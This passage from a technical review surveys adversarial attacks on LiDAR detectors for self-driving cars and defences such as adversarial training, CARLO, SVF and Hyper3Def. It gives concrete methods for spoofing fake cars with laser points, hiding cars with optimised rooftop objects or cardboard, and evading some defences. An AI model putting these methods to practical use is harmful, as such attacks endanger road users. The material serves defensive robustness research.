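A simpler explanation is that the attack shifted points in the wrong direction. All the detectors that scored higher on shifted scans are voxel-based, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan had reversed the shifts for these detectors because the reversed shifts did more harm to the original networks. Retraining may have changed which direction is harmful, as larger voxels did. If so, the reversed attack would have moved points in the direction that lowers the loss, helping the detector find the true boxes.

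Both explanations are inferences, but the results for PDV give them some support. Training PDV on the unweighted sum of clean and attacked losses removed the anomaly, and the detector then scored slightly lower under attack than on clean scans. This suggests that the adversarially trained version had become specialised for altered scans. The study doesn't state whether the researchers computed new attacks on the retrained detectors. If they reused the shifts computed on the original networks, the test measured only how well those attacks transferred.

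Even plausible scores warrant caution when a detector was trained with one-step attacks. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes networks trained this way as less robust against multi-step attacks and cites evidence that much of their apparent robustness came from gradient masking, a form of gradient obfuscation.

A multi-step test could settle the question:

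1. Run PGD directly on each retrained detector, with several hundred steps and several random starting positions.
2. Run it in both directions, normal and reversed.
3. Add the shifts computed on PointRCNN and on the segmentation network, which were already stronger for some detectors.
4. For each scan, keep the version with the highest loss, including the unaltered scan.

If SECOND's mAP stayed near 65, the training would have worked, but if it fell to 49 or below, the reported gain would have come from a weak test. Repeating the attack with the detector's predicted boxes instead of the true ones would help identify label leaking. With a one-step attack, that check wouldn't be enough by itself, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking in image networks even when the attack didn't use the true labels.

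### Training for noise and missing points

Zhang, Hou and Yuan also tested BAFT on five kinds of accidental damage to KITTI scans:

- missing beams, with all points deleted from 32 of the 64 scan lines
- missing object points, with half the points on each object deleted at random
- simulated snow
- jitter, with random shifts of 6 centimetres (standard deviation) in each coordinate
- crosstalk, with copies of 0.8% of the points moved by random distances of typically several metres

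Detectors trained with BAFT generally did better than the originals. For example, SECOND trained on removal attacks gained 3.1 points with missing beams, 3.6 with missing object points and 0.9 in snow. These gains are small, but they don't depend on how well an attack was designed.

Other researchers have trained detectors mainly to withstand such random damage. In *INTACT*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) first trained a teacher network to work under varying noise. They then used the teacher's gradients to identify the points that mattered most, and concentrated noise and deletions on those points while training a second network. The noise grew stronger as training progressed, while the share of affected points fell from 90% to 50%.

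Retraining raised SECOND's score for cars on KITTI from 65.3 to 77.2 with half the points missing, close to the original detector's 78.6 on complete scans. Under random noise, the score rose from 57.3 to 76.5. The method also helped PointPillars and two newer detectors, CenterFormer and TED. But the tests used only random noise and random deletion, not attacks optimised against the trained detectors, so they provide little evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. Darabi, Kumar and colleagues also give no scores for the retrained detectors on clean scans, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

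An earlier method from the same group did include optimised attacks. Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(h_\theta(X+\rho),\,y) + \lambda\, I(\rho;\,y')\big]$$

Here ρ is the perturbation, y′ is the network's output and I is their mutual information. I measures how much the output reveals about the perturbation, and is zero if the output doesn't depend on it. Training with the full penalty from the start made the networks forget what they had learned, so the researchers introduced it gradually. They report gains of 5 to 10% in mAP for PointPillars, SECOND and TED. Under the IFGM attack, TED's score for pedestrians rose from 55.83 to 66.27.

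The theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than these results. Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues derive an upper bound of √(I/2) on the average rise in errors, which would limit the rise to 10 percentage points when I = 0.02. But the bound doesn't guarantee robustness, even against the perturbations used in training. If every one of those perturbations made a two-class network give the wrong answer, the output for a given input would be the same whichever perturbation was applied, so I could be zero although every answer had changed from right to wrong.

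### Newer detectors are about as vulnerable

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, to see whether recent designs had become more robust without special training. CenterPoint divides space into voxels and finds objects as peaks on a top-down map. PillarNeSt combines pillars with a stronger image-style network. FocalFormer3D adds a transformer that searches for objects missed in earlier passes.

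Three of the five attacks shifted, removed or added points to lower the detector's confidence in its boxes. The fourth altered the features inside the network that contribute most to detection. The fifth was *LiDAttack*, which searches for harmful points using only the detector's outputs. The table shows the relative fall in average precision (AP) for cars on nuScenes, so 50% means the detector lost half its original score.

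| Detector | Clean mAP, all classes | Shifting | Removal | Addition | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 25.9% | 85.4% | 8.6% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2% | 24.6% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% | 16.6% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9% | 20.6% | 7.8% | 17.5% |

The type of detector mattered more than its age. Shifting points did the most damage to the two voxel-based detectors, while adding points did the most to the two pillar-based ones. FocalFormer3D resisted shifting better than CenterPoint on nuScenes, but on Waymo FocalFormer3D lost 88.5% of its AP for cars and CenterPoint lost 91.0%. Cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians were often easier to hide than cars. On nuScenes, shifting reduced CenterPoint's AP for these classes by 85.8% and FocalFormer3D's by 81.5%.

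Most errors were missed objects rather than false detections. Even when a detector found an object, the attacks often rotated its box, and heading was the box property most sensitive to them. A rotated box can mislead the software that predicts where a car will go next. Objects within 20 metres usually resisted attacks better than distant ones because they return more points, but shifting worked about equally well at all distances.

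*ATLAS*, a June 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, tested nine Waymo detectors under simulated laser attacks and found another trade-off. Detectors that scored higher on clean data were more resistant to attacks that remove objects but more easily fooled by attacks that inject fake cars. One suspected cause is the common practice of pasting copied objects into training scans, which resembles an injection attack.

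Chandorkar and colleagues also conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the weights, because *LiDAttack* rarely cut AP by more than 2.6%. Other results make this doubtful. The *LiDAttack* paper reports success rates of nearly 100% on three detectors with about 40 altered points. Success on targeted objects isn't the same measure as AP over a dataset, but a third study found that the same method cut mAP by about 25%.

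### Reconciling the results for PointPillars

The third study, *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, October 2026), presents a framework for testing detectors and segmentation networks, but it tests no defences. Each network runs in its own software environment and, on request, returns a description of itself, its predictions or the gradient of its loss. The framework can therefore run the same attacks on different networks without rebuilding their code. It measures the mAP ratio for detectors, the overlap between predicted and true labels for segmentation networks, and the distance between the clean and altered point clouds.

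The two larger studies disagree about PointPillars. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that it lost 93% of its mAP under shifting, while voxel-based detectors were much more robust. Chandorkar and colleagues found almost the reverse. In LiDAR-SHIELD, a PGD attack with a budget of 10 centimetres left PointPillars with 10.6% of its mAP on KITTI and 3.5% on scans from the CARLA simulator, while the voxel-based SECOND kept 65.5% and 73.2%. The large loss for PointPillars is therefore repeatable, at least with PGD.

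The most likely cause of the difference is the attack. PGD raised the whole detection loss, whereas the shifting attack in the 2026 study lowered the confidence of predicted boxes. Chandorkar and colleagues expected such differences and chose their attacks so that each detector faced at least one suited to its weaknesses. The scoring rules can't explain the difference. The centre-distance rule of nuScenes is more lenient than KITTI's overlap test, but PointPillars also lost only 9.4% of its AP for cars on Waymo, which uses overlap.

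Each study probably used a shifting attack that was strong against one type of detector and weak against the other. PGD shifts computed on SECOND itself were less effective against it than shifts computed on PointRCNN, which already gave reason to doubt the earlier study's high scores for voxel-based detectors. As with the classifier defences, the low scores are the reliable ones. They show that PointPillars is vulnerable to PGD and CenterPoint to the confidence attack. Neither study shows whether pillars or voxels are the safer design.

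### Segmentation networks

Many segmentation networks first turn the scan into a range image, in which each pixel corresponds to one beam direction. Changing only the distance stored in a pixel moves the point along its beam, as a laser attack does.

LiDAR-SHIELD tested the segmentation network LENet on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. It measured the overlap between predicted and true labels as mean intersection over union (mIoU). LENet scored 64.7 on clean scans and 38.3 under PGD with ε = 0.3. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients, lowered the score to 19.5 at the same ε.

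A gradient-free method should not beat a good gradient attack so clearly, and the PGD settings may explain why this one did. The attack took 40 steps of ε/40 each, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if all 40 steps went in the same direction. Larger steps would probably have given a lower score, so the PGD results overstate LENet's robustness.

Recent defences for segmentation leave the same gap as those for detectors. *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes training networks on a wide range of shifts and missing points, but the aim is to prepare them for bad weather, not optimised attacks. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) addresses attacks, but its defence cleans the scan before segmentation instead of training the network on altered scans. Such a defence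 needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, like those that defeated DUP-Net and rotation.

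## Training against spoofed vehicles and physical objects

Retraining can greatly reduce the success of attacks that a laser or solid object could physically produce. However, a detector trained to reject fake vehicles tends to miss more real ones, and a detector trained to find hidden vehicles may accept more fakes. These findings come from fewer and smaller experiments than those on digital attacks, and in most of them researchers used a computer to insert the laser's or object's points into recorded scans.

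### Why a few dozen points can pass for a car

The 2019 attack on Apollo needed only 60 fake points, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. A real car returns few points if it is far away or something blocks the view of it, so an unobstructed car 6 metres ahead can't look that sparse. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Jiachen Sun's group suspected that the attack worked because detectors ignore this.

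In one test, researchers took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved each car's points to a spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor, leaving out the object that had hidden it. They did the same with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every car, including one with only 38 points, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in nearly all cases.

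Sun's group attributes this to how detectors learn. Training teaches them to draw a full box around a partly visible car, using features computed from small neighbourhoods of points. A truck that hides a car may be many metres in front of it, so the network can learn to draw the car's full box without linking the car to the truck.

This weakness allows an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. The attacker copies the points of a partly hidden car, or renders them from a 3D car model, and moves each point onto the nearest laser direction. The group limited the attack to the 200 points within 10 degrees that their equipment could spoof on a VLP-16. With more than 60 points, the fake car fooled all three detectors over 80% of the time. By contrast, 20 patterns optimised against Apollo with the 2019 method never fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. The attack also became more successful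 as PointPillars and PointRCNN grew more accurate during training.

### Retraining on fake vehicles

To reduce this weakness through training, the group then rendered another 100 patterns of 60 points and inserted two of them into every KITTI training scan, in places where nothing blocked the view. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. But average precision on clean scans fell by more than 10% in KITTI's "Hard" category, which contains the most heavily hidden cars.

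This was a weak form of adversarial training, because the group fixed the patterns in advance and didn't optimise new ones against the changing weights. Training on stronger attacks would probably still have made the detector miss some real cars. A fake car has the same points as a partly hidden real one, but the training data labelled the fake as background and the real one as a car. A detector can tell them apart only by using evidence from elsewhere in the scan, such as a truck blocking the view. If its features don't capture that evidence, training it to reject fakes also trains it to reject partly hidden cars.

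### Checking whether light passes through the car

Sun's group proposed two defences based on the evidence that spoofed vehicles lack. The first, CARLO, leaves the detector unchanged and checks whether too many laser beams pass through each bounding box the detector outputs.

CARLO's more accurate test divides the box B into cells 25 centimetres wide. A cell counts as free if a laser beam passed through it on the way to a more distant point:

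$$f_B = \frac{\text{free cells in } B}{\text{all cells in } B}$$

A box 4.5 metres long, 1.75 metres wide and 1.5 metres high contains 756 cells, each 25 centimetres across. In a real car, the beams stop at the nearest surfaces and don't reach most of the cells behind them. In a fake car of 60 points, most beams continue to the road and buildings beyond, and the cells they cross count as free. The ranges for the share of free cells in real and fake cars didn't overlap, even when the box was slightly misplaced, but the test took about 100 milliseconds per car.

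A faster test takes about 5 milliseconds. It considers all the beams aimed at the box and counts where their points lie:

$$g_B = \frac{N_{behind}}{N_{in\ front} + N_{inside} + N_{behind}}$$

Suppose a fake car supplies 60 points and 1,900 other beams reach the scene behind it, so g is 1,900/1,960, or 0.97. If a real car returns 1,800 points and lets 100 beams through its windows, g is 0.05. Points on the ground make this difference less clear when the box is misplaced. CARLO therefore uses the fast test to decide the clear cases and the slow one for the rest. This combined process takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car.

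CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. It also slightly improved detection on clean data, because it removed ordinary errors such as a flower bed reported as a car. At most 0.5% of the boxes it rejected were real vehicles, all at least 40 metres away.

The group's adaptive attack tried to shrink the reported box so that a smaller share of it would be free space. This failed, but the attacker could only rotate the whole pattern or change its distance, which has little effect on the box's size. An attacker who could redesign the pattern might do better.

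*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a simpler way to evade CARLO by placing the fake car further away. Fewer beams cross a distant box, so CARLO has less evidence. Beyond the area close in front of the vehicle, simple fakes succeeded about as often with CARLO as without a defence. A fake that started far away and moved closer evaded CARLO for many scans. *Navigating Threats* likewise describes CARLO as a defence against basic spoofing, particularly close in front of the vehicle.

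CARLO also depends on the attacker having too few points. Sato and colleagues later injected over 6,000 points into a VLP-16. If an attacker replaced the echo on every beam that crosses the box, no beam would reach the scene behind it, and both ratios would look normal. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier defences for being tied to particular attacks or fixed rules. They instead examine the local parts of an obstacle, which they found differ clearly between fake and real obstacles.

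### Sequential view fusion

The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), gives the detector itself the information about blocked light. It first arranges the points in a front view, much like the range images that segmentation networks use. With angular steps Δφ horizontally and Δθ vertically, the point (x, y, z) falls in

$$\text{column} = \left\lfloor \frac{\mathrm{atan2}(y, x)}{\Delta\varphi} \right\rfloor,\qquad \text{row} = \left\lfloor \frac{\mathrm{atan2}\big(z, \sqrt{x^2+y^2}\big)}{\Delta\theta} \right\rfloor$$

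A hidden car and the truck in front of it appear next to each other in this image, even if they are 20 metres apart on the road. A sparse fake car shows up as scattered pixels surrounded by background.

Adding the front view didn't help by itself. Sun's group rebuilt MV3D and MVF, two existing designs that combine the front view with other views, and both were as easy to fool as PointPillars because the top-down or 3D features dominated the decision. SVF therefore processes the views in sequence. A segmentation network first uses the front view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF appends this probability to the point's coordinates and passes the result to an ordinary detector.

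| Defence | Average attack success | PointPillars, clean AP | PointRCNN, clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| CARLO | 5.5% | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| SVF | 2.3% | 74.1 | 76.6 |

The AP figures are for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI. SVF lowered AP by two to three points. The researchers attribute the drop to training SVF's two networks separately and expect better tuning to reverse it.

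The group trained SVF on ordinary KITTI scans without any fake cars, so its resistance comes from information about which objects block others. In an adaptive test, they moved fake cars to raise the scores the segmentation network gave them. Every fake averaged below 0.2, while real vehicles averaged 0.73. As with CARLO, the attacker could only rotate and shift a fixed pattern. Retraining SVF on optimised fakes would be a useful next experiment because it would show whether a network with this occlusion information can reject fakes and still find hidden cars.

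### An object on the roof

Retraining has worked much better against physical objects that hide a car. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a single object that could hide almost any car when placed on its roof (*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*). They chose the roof because other traffic rarely blocks it and people already carry furniture and canoes there.

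The object starts as a sphere made of 320 triangles with 162 corners. Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Fit a digital car model to the target's points, to find the centre of its roof.
2. Place the object there and calculate where the beams of a simulated HDL-64E would hit its triangles.
3. Add the resulting points to the scan and run the detector.
4. Move the corners to lower the detector's confidence in every box that overlaps the car.

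If box y has confidence s and overlaps the true box y* by IoU(y*, y), the attack minimises

$$L = \sum_{y} -\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1 - s) \;+\; \lambda L_{smooth}$$

The second term keeps the surface smooth. Each corner must stay within 70 centimetres of the object's centre in length and width, and within 50 centimetres in height. The object's new points always lie along real beam directions, while most points shifted by PGD do not. But Tu and colleagues kept every original point, including any the object should have hidden.

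A single shape was optimised over thousands of cars in the KITTI training set and tested on others. It hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR, a detector that uses a top-down grid, had previously found. A PIXOR variant that also uses point density missed 80.9%. The shape hid 57.5% of cars from PointPillars but only 32.3% from PointRCNN, which it hardly affected near the sensor, where cars return many points.

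Familiar objects also hid cars. A couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR without any optimisation, and 68.6% after the attack moved the couch's corners by up to 3 centimetres.

Tu and colleagues then retrained PIXOR in two ways. In random augmentation, they put a randomly shaped object on one car in every training scan. In adversarial training, they updated the object against the detector's current weights once per detector update, and restarted it from a new random shape every 30 steps. The table shows how often the objects hid a car.

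| Object on the roof | Ordinary training | Random objects | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely optimised shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bicycle | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Clean AP rose from 74.4 to 74.9 after training with random objects and fell to 74.0 after adversarial training. Both changes are small, and the drop is much smaller than the loss from training on fake cars. An object on a car's roof doesn't make the car's label wrong, because there is still a car underneath.

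The test was also fair, since the researchers optimised a new shape against each retrained detector. PIXOR's grid blocks the gradient, so they had to search by repeatedly combining and altering the best shapes. That search did about as well as a gradient attack on the density variant, which suggests that missing gradients don't explain the improvement.

Most of the gain came from training on random shapes, so the original weakness seems to have come largely from a lack of training examples of cars carrying cargo. Adversarial training removed a further 3.6 percentage points for the free shape. These results cover one detector and objects in one position, so they don't show whether the retrained PIXOR would detect a car with pieces of cardboard beside it.

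### The rooftop attack under a common protocol

Later studies of such objects used different sensors, detectors and scores, and few shared their code. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the rooftop attack on five detectors with the same data and settings. They also tested a plain sphere on the roof as a control, to show how much of the attack's effect comes from the optimised shape.

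Their version of the attack uses a different loss and simpler gradient steps, with the step size tuned for each detector. The table shows the relative drop in 3D mAP on KITTI.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Tu and colleagues' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.0% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 35.2% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
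| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% |

The older attack did less damage to PV-RCNN than the sphere it started from, so its settings didn't suit every detector. Tu and colleagues had used it to hide 57.5% of cars from PointPillars, but it cut that detector's mAP by only 12.2% when Cheng and colleagues scored boxes from above, as the earlier study did. A fall in mAP isn't the same measure as the share of cars lost, and the search methods differed, but the often-quoted 80% success rate applies to PIXOR and shouldn't be taken as typical.

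On simulated scans from CARLA, the plain sphere harmed three of the five detectors as much as the new attack did. SECOND's mAP, for example, fell by 47.0% with the sphere and 46.1% with the attack's optimised object. This supports training on random cargo.

The optimised shape mattered more when Cheng and colleagues simulated a car cutting in ahead of the vehicle. PointPillars had an mAP of 0.61 without an object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the optimised shape. After they added random noise to the scans, the scores were 0.73, 0.41 and 0.19, so the noise made the attack stronger.

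The group also 3D-printed an object and placed it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR. They present this as a demonstration that the attack works outside simulation, but they give no success rate. They left physical tests out of the protocol because of their cost and the lack of a standard set-up. They tested no defences. Running the new attack against detectors trained on random cargo would show how much of the earlier improvement remains.

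### Training examples that stay on the beams

*3D-VField* (2021) applies the ray rule during training. It bends the surfaces of cars already in the training scans rather than adding objects. Each point may move only along its own beam, by a distance set by a vector field. The field is a set of arrows arranged around a standard object and scaled to the size of the car. For each point, the method finds the nearest arrows and averages them, with weights that depend on their distance. If two equally close arrows would push a point 10 centimetres towards the sensor and 6 centimetres away from it, the point moves 2 centimetres towards the sensor. Neighbouring points share most of their arrows, so they move by similar amounts and the surface gets smooth dents and bulges.

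*3D-VField* groups cars by their orientation relative to the sensor and learns a separate field for each group, because a single field for all cars produced very little deformation.

*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) extends the method to segmentation. The researchers first optimise the displacement vectors against a detector with frozen weights, then fix the vectors and use them to deform other objects of the same class during training. This takes less compute than running PGD for every batch.

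The deformations are meant to help detectors recognise vehicles that look different from those in the training data, such as unfamiliar models or cars in another dataset. Better detection of these vehicles wouldn't show that a detector is secure, because an attacker could optimise a new shape against the retrained detector. The deformations also keep every point, so they don't prepare a network for missing or injected points.

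### Cars detected where there are no points

Shadow Hack, the attack that uses reflective sheets to imitate the shadow behind a car, exploits a flaw in the training labels. *Invisible but Detected* found that, of the 28,242 boxes labelled as cars in KITTI, 332 contain no points and 2,820 contain ten or fewer. The people who labelled the scans could also see camera images, so they could mark cars that had few or no LiDAR points. A network trained on these labels can learn to report a car from the gap where its points should be.

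The sheet found to cause false detections over the widest range of distances was 5 metres long and about 1.5 metres wide, close to the shape of a car's shadow. In simulation, it produced false detections in nearly every scan at 11 to 21 metres with PointPillars, and at 8 to 23 metres with SECOND-IoU, a variant of SECOND. It produced none with PointRCNN, which builds its boxes from the points on an object. The range was much narrower in the physical test, where the sensor stood still.

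| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Changing the training data weakened the attack without any adversarial examples. PointPillars resisted the attack when trained on nuScenes or Lyft, which label only objects with LiDAR points. Relabelling KITTI by a similar rule and retraining PointPillars on it also made the attack much less effective. But labels for fully hidden cars help a vehicle keep track of them, so removing those labels makes tracking harder.

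Sato and colleagues found the opposite for laser attacks, where detectors trained on nuScenes and Lyft were the easiest to fool with a few random points. A detector's training dataset may therefore protect it against one kind of fake car but leave it vulnerable to another.

The group's defence, BBValidator, works after detection. It raises the floor of each reported box by a few centimetres to exclude the road, counts the remaining points and rejects the box if there are too few. With the floor raised 5 centimetres and a minimum of eight points, it stopped all 111 attacks that had succeeded without it. Clean AP on KITTI barely changed, although higher minimums occasionally removed real vehicles in a separate simulation. An attacker who knew the rule could try placing a few small objects on the sheet to supply the missing points, so the result applies only to the original attack.

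### When the attacker picks a different attack

Some researchers, including Zhang, Liu and colleagues in *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2024), object to adversarial training because it assumes that the defender knows which attack is coming. The paper also claims, with less support, that earlier studies found such training ineffective. It cites Tu and colleagues among those studies, but their rooftop results show the opposite, with the attack success rate falling from 77.3% to 10.8%.

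The clearest evidence comes from Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*. They trained PointPillars against three attacks, separately and together:

- hiding a car with three pieces of cardboard above it
- hiding a car with 200 laser points above it
- creating a fake car with 100 laser points

They assumed that the attacker could obtain the retrained detector and optimise all three attacks against it. The table shows each attack's success on KITTI and the AP on clean scans.

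| Trained against | Cardboard hiding | Laser hiding | Fake car | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 69.5% | 65.6% | 83.4 |
| Cardboard hiding | 7.1% | 27.3% | 71.4% | 81.8 |
| Laser hiding | 22.1% | 11.7% | 61.0% | 77.5 |
| Fake car | 88.5% | 77.2% | 5.6% | 76.2 |
| All three | 38.3% | 58.1% | 52.0% | 76.1 |

Training against one hiding attack also helped against the other, so a defender doesn't need to know the exact method. The type of attack matters more, since training against fake cars made both hiding attacks more successful. This happened because a detector that needs more evidence to report a car also misses more real ones.

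Training on all three attacks avoided the worst failures but gave weak protection against each. It did worse against laser hiding than training on cardboard alone, even though its training data included laser hiding. The detector may have been unable to satisfy both goals, or alternating between them may have worked badly. The researchers didn't try a weighting scheme such as BAFT or a design like SVF that could use the evidence behind a fake car.

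Mixed training is the best of the four options against an attacker who always chooses the most successful attack, but that attack still works 58.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues reduced this to 24.2% with Hyper3Def, which keeps changing the detector. A second network uses random numbers to generate new weights for some of PointPillars' layers, and four of the resulting detectors vote on each car. Even an attacker who has the second network doesn't know which weights the vehicle is using.

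Clean AP fell to 73.3, but using the original detector's box wherever the two detectors agreed raised it to 83.0. The same correction also brought the detector trained on all three attacks back to 83.0. Much of the apparent loss from training was therefore in the exact position of the boxes.

In a physical test, the group used cardboard on tripods to hide a parked car from a real LiDAR, and a version of Hyper3Def recovered the car in five of seven successful attacks. They didn't run the adversarially trained detectors in this test, so the table's results for those detectors come only from digital tests. They acknowledge that Hyper3Def may fail if an attacker injects the recorded points of a complete car.

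### Removing suspicious points before detection

Zhang and colleagues designed a defence against hidden cars that works without examples of the attack. It processes each scan between the sensor and the detector, removing the road surface and looking for a cluster of points in the lane ahead. If it finds one but the detector reports nothing, the vehicle slows down and a search begins.

The search places three boxes within the cluster, deletes the points inside them and runs the detector again. A small network proposes the boxes and learns from a reward:

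$$R = C + \alpha I - \beta V$$

C is the detector's confidence that the remaining points include a car. I measures the overlap with areas whose removal helped in earlier attempts. V is the total volume of the boxes, and including it makes the search less likely to delete the car itself. Once the detector finds a car, the defence deletes the same areas from the next three scans. It confirms the attack if the detector finds the car in at least two of them.

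Across four attacks on KITTI scans, the search found 81% to 97% of the hidden cars and took 2.6 to 5.1 seconds per scan. For the rooftop object designed by Tu and colleagues, it found 81% to 86% in 4.0 to 4.6 seconds. With a real LiDAR and a parked Ford, it found 81% to 89% in 2.5 to 3.7 seconds. Each figure comes from about 30 scans.

In the same study, an adversarially trained detector found only about 10% of the hidden cars. This was a poor test of training because the researchers added just 100 attacked scans per attack to the training set, whereas Tu and colleagues placed an object in every scan. Xu and colleagues also cut the success rate of a similar cardboard attack to 7.1% by training on it.

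Speed is the main practical problem. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 49 metres in 3.5 seconds, which is more than the starting distance in some of the tests. The researchers therefore assumed that the vehicle slows down, and tested its reaction at speeds up to 32 km/h. On a computer designed for vehicles, Xu and colleagues' search took 8.1 seconds per scan with an attack and 0.9 seconds without one. A typical LiDAR produces a new scan every 0.1 seconds.

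How well the check works also depends on the attacker's goal. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it cut the success rates of the two hiding attacks to 3.2% and 1.2% but left the fake-car attack at 65.6%, the same as without a defence. The check runs only when the detector reports nothing, so a falsely detected car never triggers it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, replaced the slow search with a generative model. Zhang and colleagues explain in a poster for the 2026 NDSS conference that the model predicts the surface of the hidden car, which is used as a reference to find and remove nearby points that don't belong to it. They report high detection rates "with minimal latency".

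These checks need adaptive tests as much as trained networks do. The 2024 study gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector but didn't test attacks designed to defeat the search. Its researchers assumed an attacker would use as few objects as possible, and they concede in their 2025 paper that extra objects could make the search less effective. An attacker might also place an object so close to the car that any box covering it also deletes much of the car. Against the newer version, the attacker could look for objects that the generative model mistakes for part of the car's surface. A fair comparison with adversarial training would require optimising the number, shape and position of the objects against the check and the detector together.

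## Robustness in complete perception and driving systems

Adversarial training of a LiDAR detector makes a vehicle safer only if it also improves the output of the full perception system. Experiments have found that later stages can compensate for detector errors, as when object tracking keeps track of a car that the detector misses in a few scans. They have also found that another input, such as a camera, can make the system vulnerable again by giving the attacker a second way to influence the result.

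### What happens when the sensors disagree

Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, run a separate detector on each sensor and merge the results by fixed rules. Other designs use one network for both sensors. It can join the inputs at its first layer (early fusion) or process each in its own branch and join the features later (late fusion).

Designers expect fusion to help against attacks because at least one sensor should still be right. But a system with two sensors also needs a rule for disagreements, and simple rules protect against only one kind of attack:

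| Rule | Fake object, in the LiDAR data only | Real object, missing from the LiDAR data only |
|---|---|---|
| Report an object if both sensors detect it | Rejected | Missed |
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | Accepted | Reported |

A fusion network learns its own rule in training, but it faces the same choice.

An attacker can also make the sensors appear to agree on a false object without interfering with the camera. A camera shows the direction of a car but not its distance. If a real car is 30 metres ahead and the attacker injects LiDAR points 10 metres ahead in the same direction, the fake points fall inside the camera's box around the real car. Spencer Hallyburton's group exploited this missing distance information in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. A size check might expose the fake, since points within that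 box would span only 60 centimetres at 10 metres. A fake closer to the real car's distance would be harder to notice.

### Attacking a detector through its camera

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2020 rooftop attack to MMF, a fusion network that has a branch for each sensor and projects image features into 3D before joining them with LiDAR features. The researchers optimised the object's colours as well as its shape, and drew the same object into the image and the scan. They also removed the LiDAR points that the object would hide, which the 2020 attack had left in place.

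They optimised one object for all the cars in KITTI and another for Xenith, a larger dataset from North American cities. The table shows how many of the previously detected cars each object hid. A car counted as hidden if no reported box overlapped it by more than 70%.

| Detector | Target of the attack | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| LiDAR and camera | None (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
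| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| LiDAR and camera | Camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| LiDAR and camera | Both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Fusion removed most of the LiDAR attack's effect, leaving it little more harmful than a random object. But fusion also let attackers target the camera. Against the strongest attack, the fusion detector was about as vulnerable as the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and nearly twice as vulnerable on Xenith. Making the LiDAR branch perfectly robust would have helped very little on Xenith, because attacking the camera branch alone hid almost as many cars as attacking both.

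The object also caused false detections in 11.8% of cases on Xenith, some of them far away. These occur when the network matches image features to the wrong LiDAR points. Two surfaces 40 metres apart in depth can appear side by side in an image, so the network may match a point on a distant wall to features from the object on the roof. Small timing differences worsen the mismatch because the LiDAR sweeps continuously while the camera captures a single instant.

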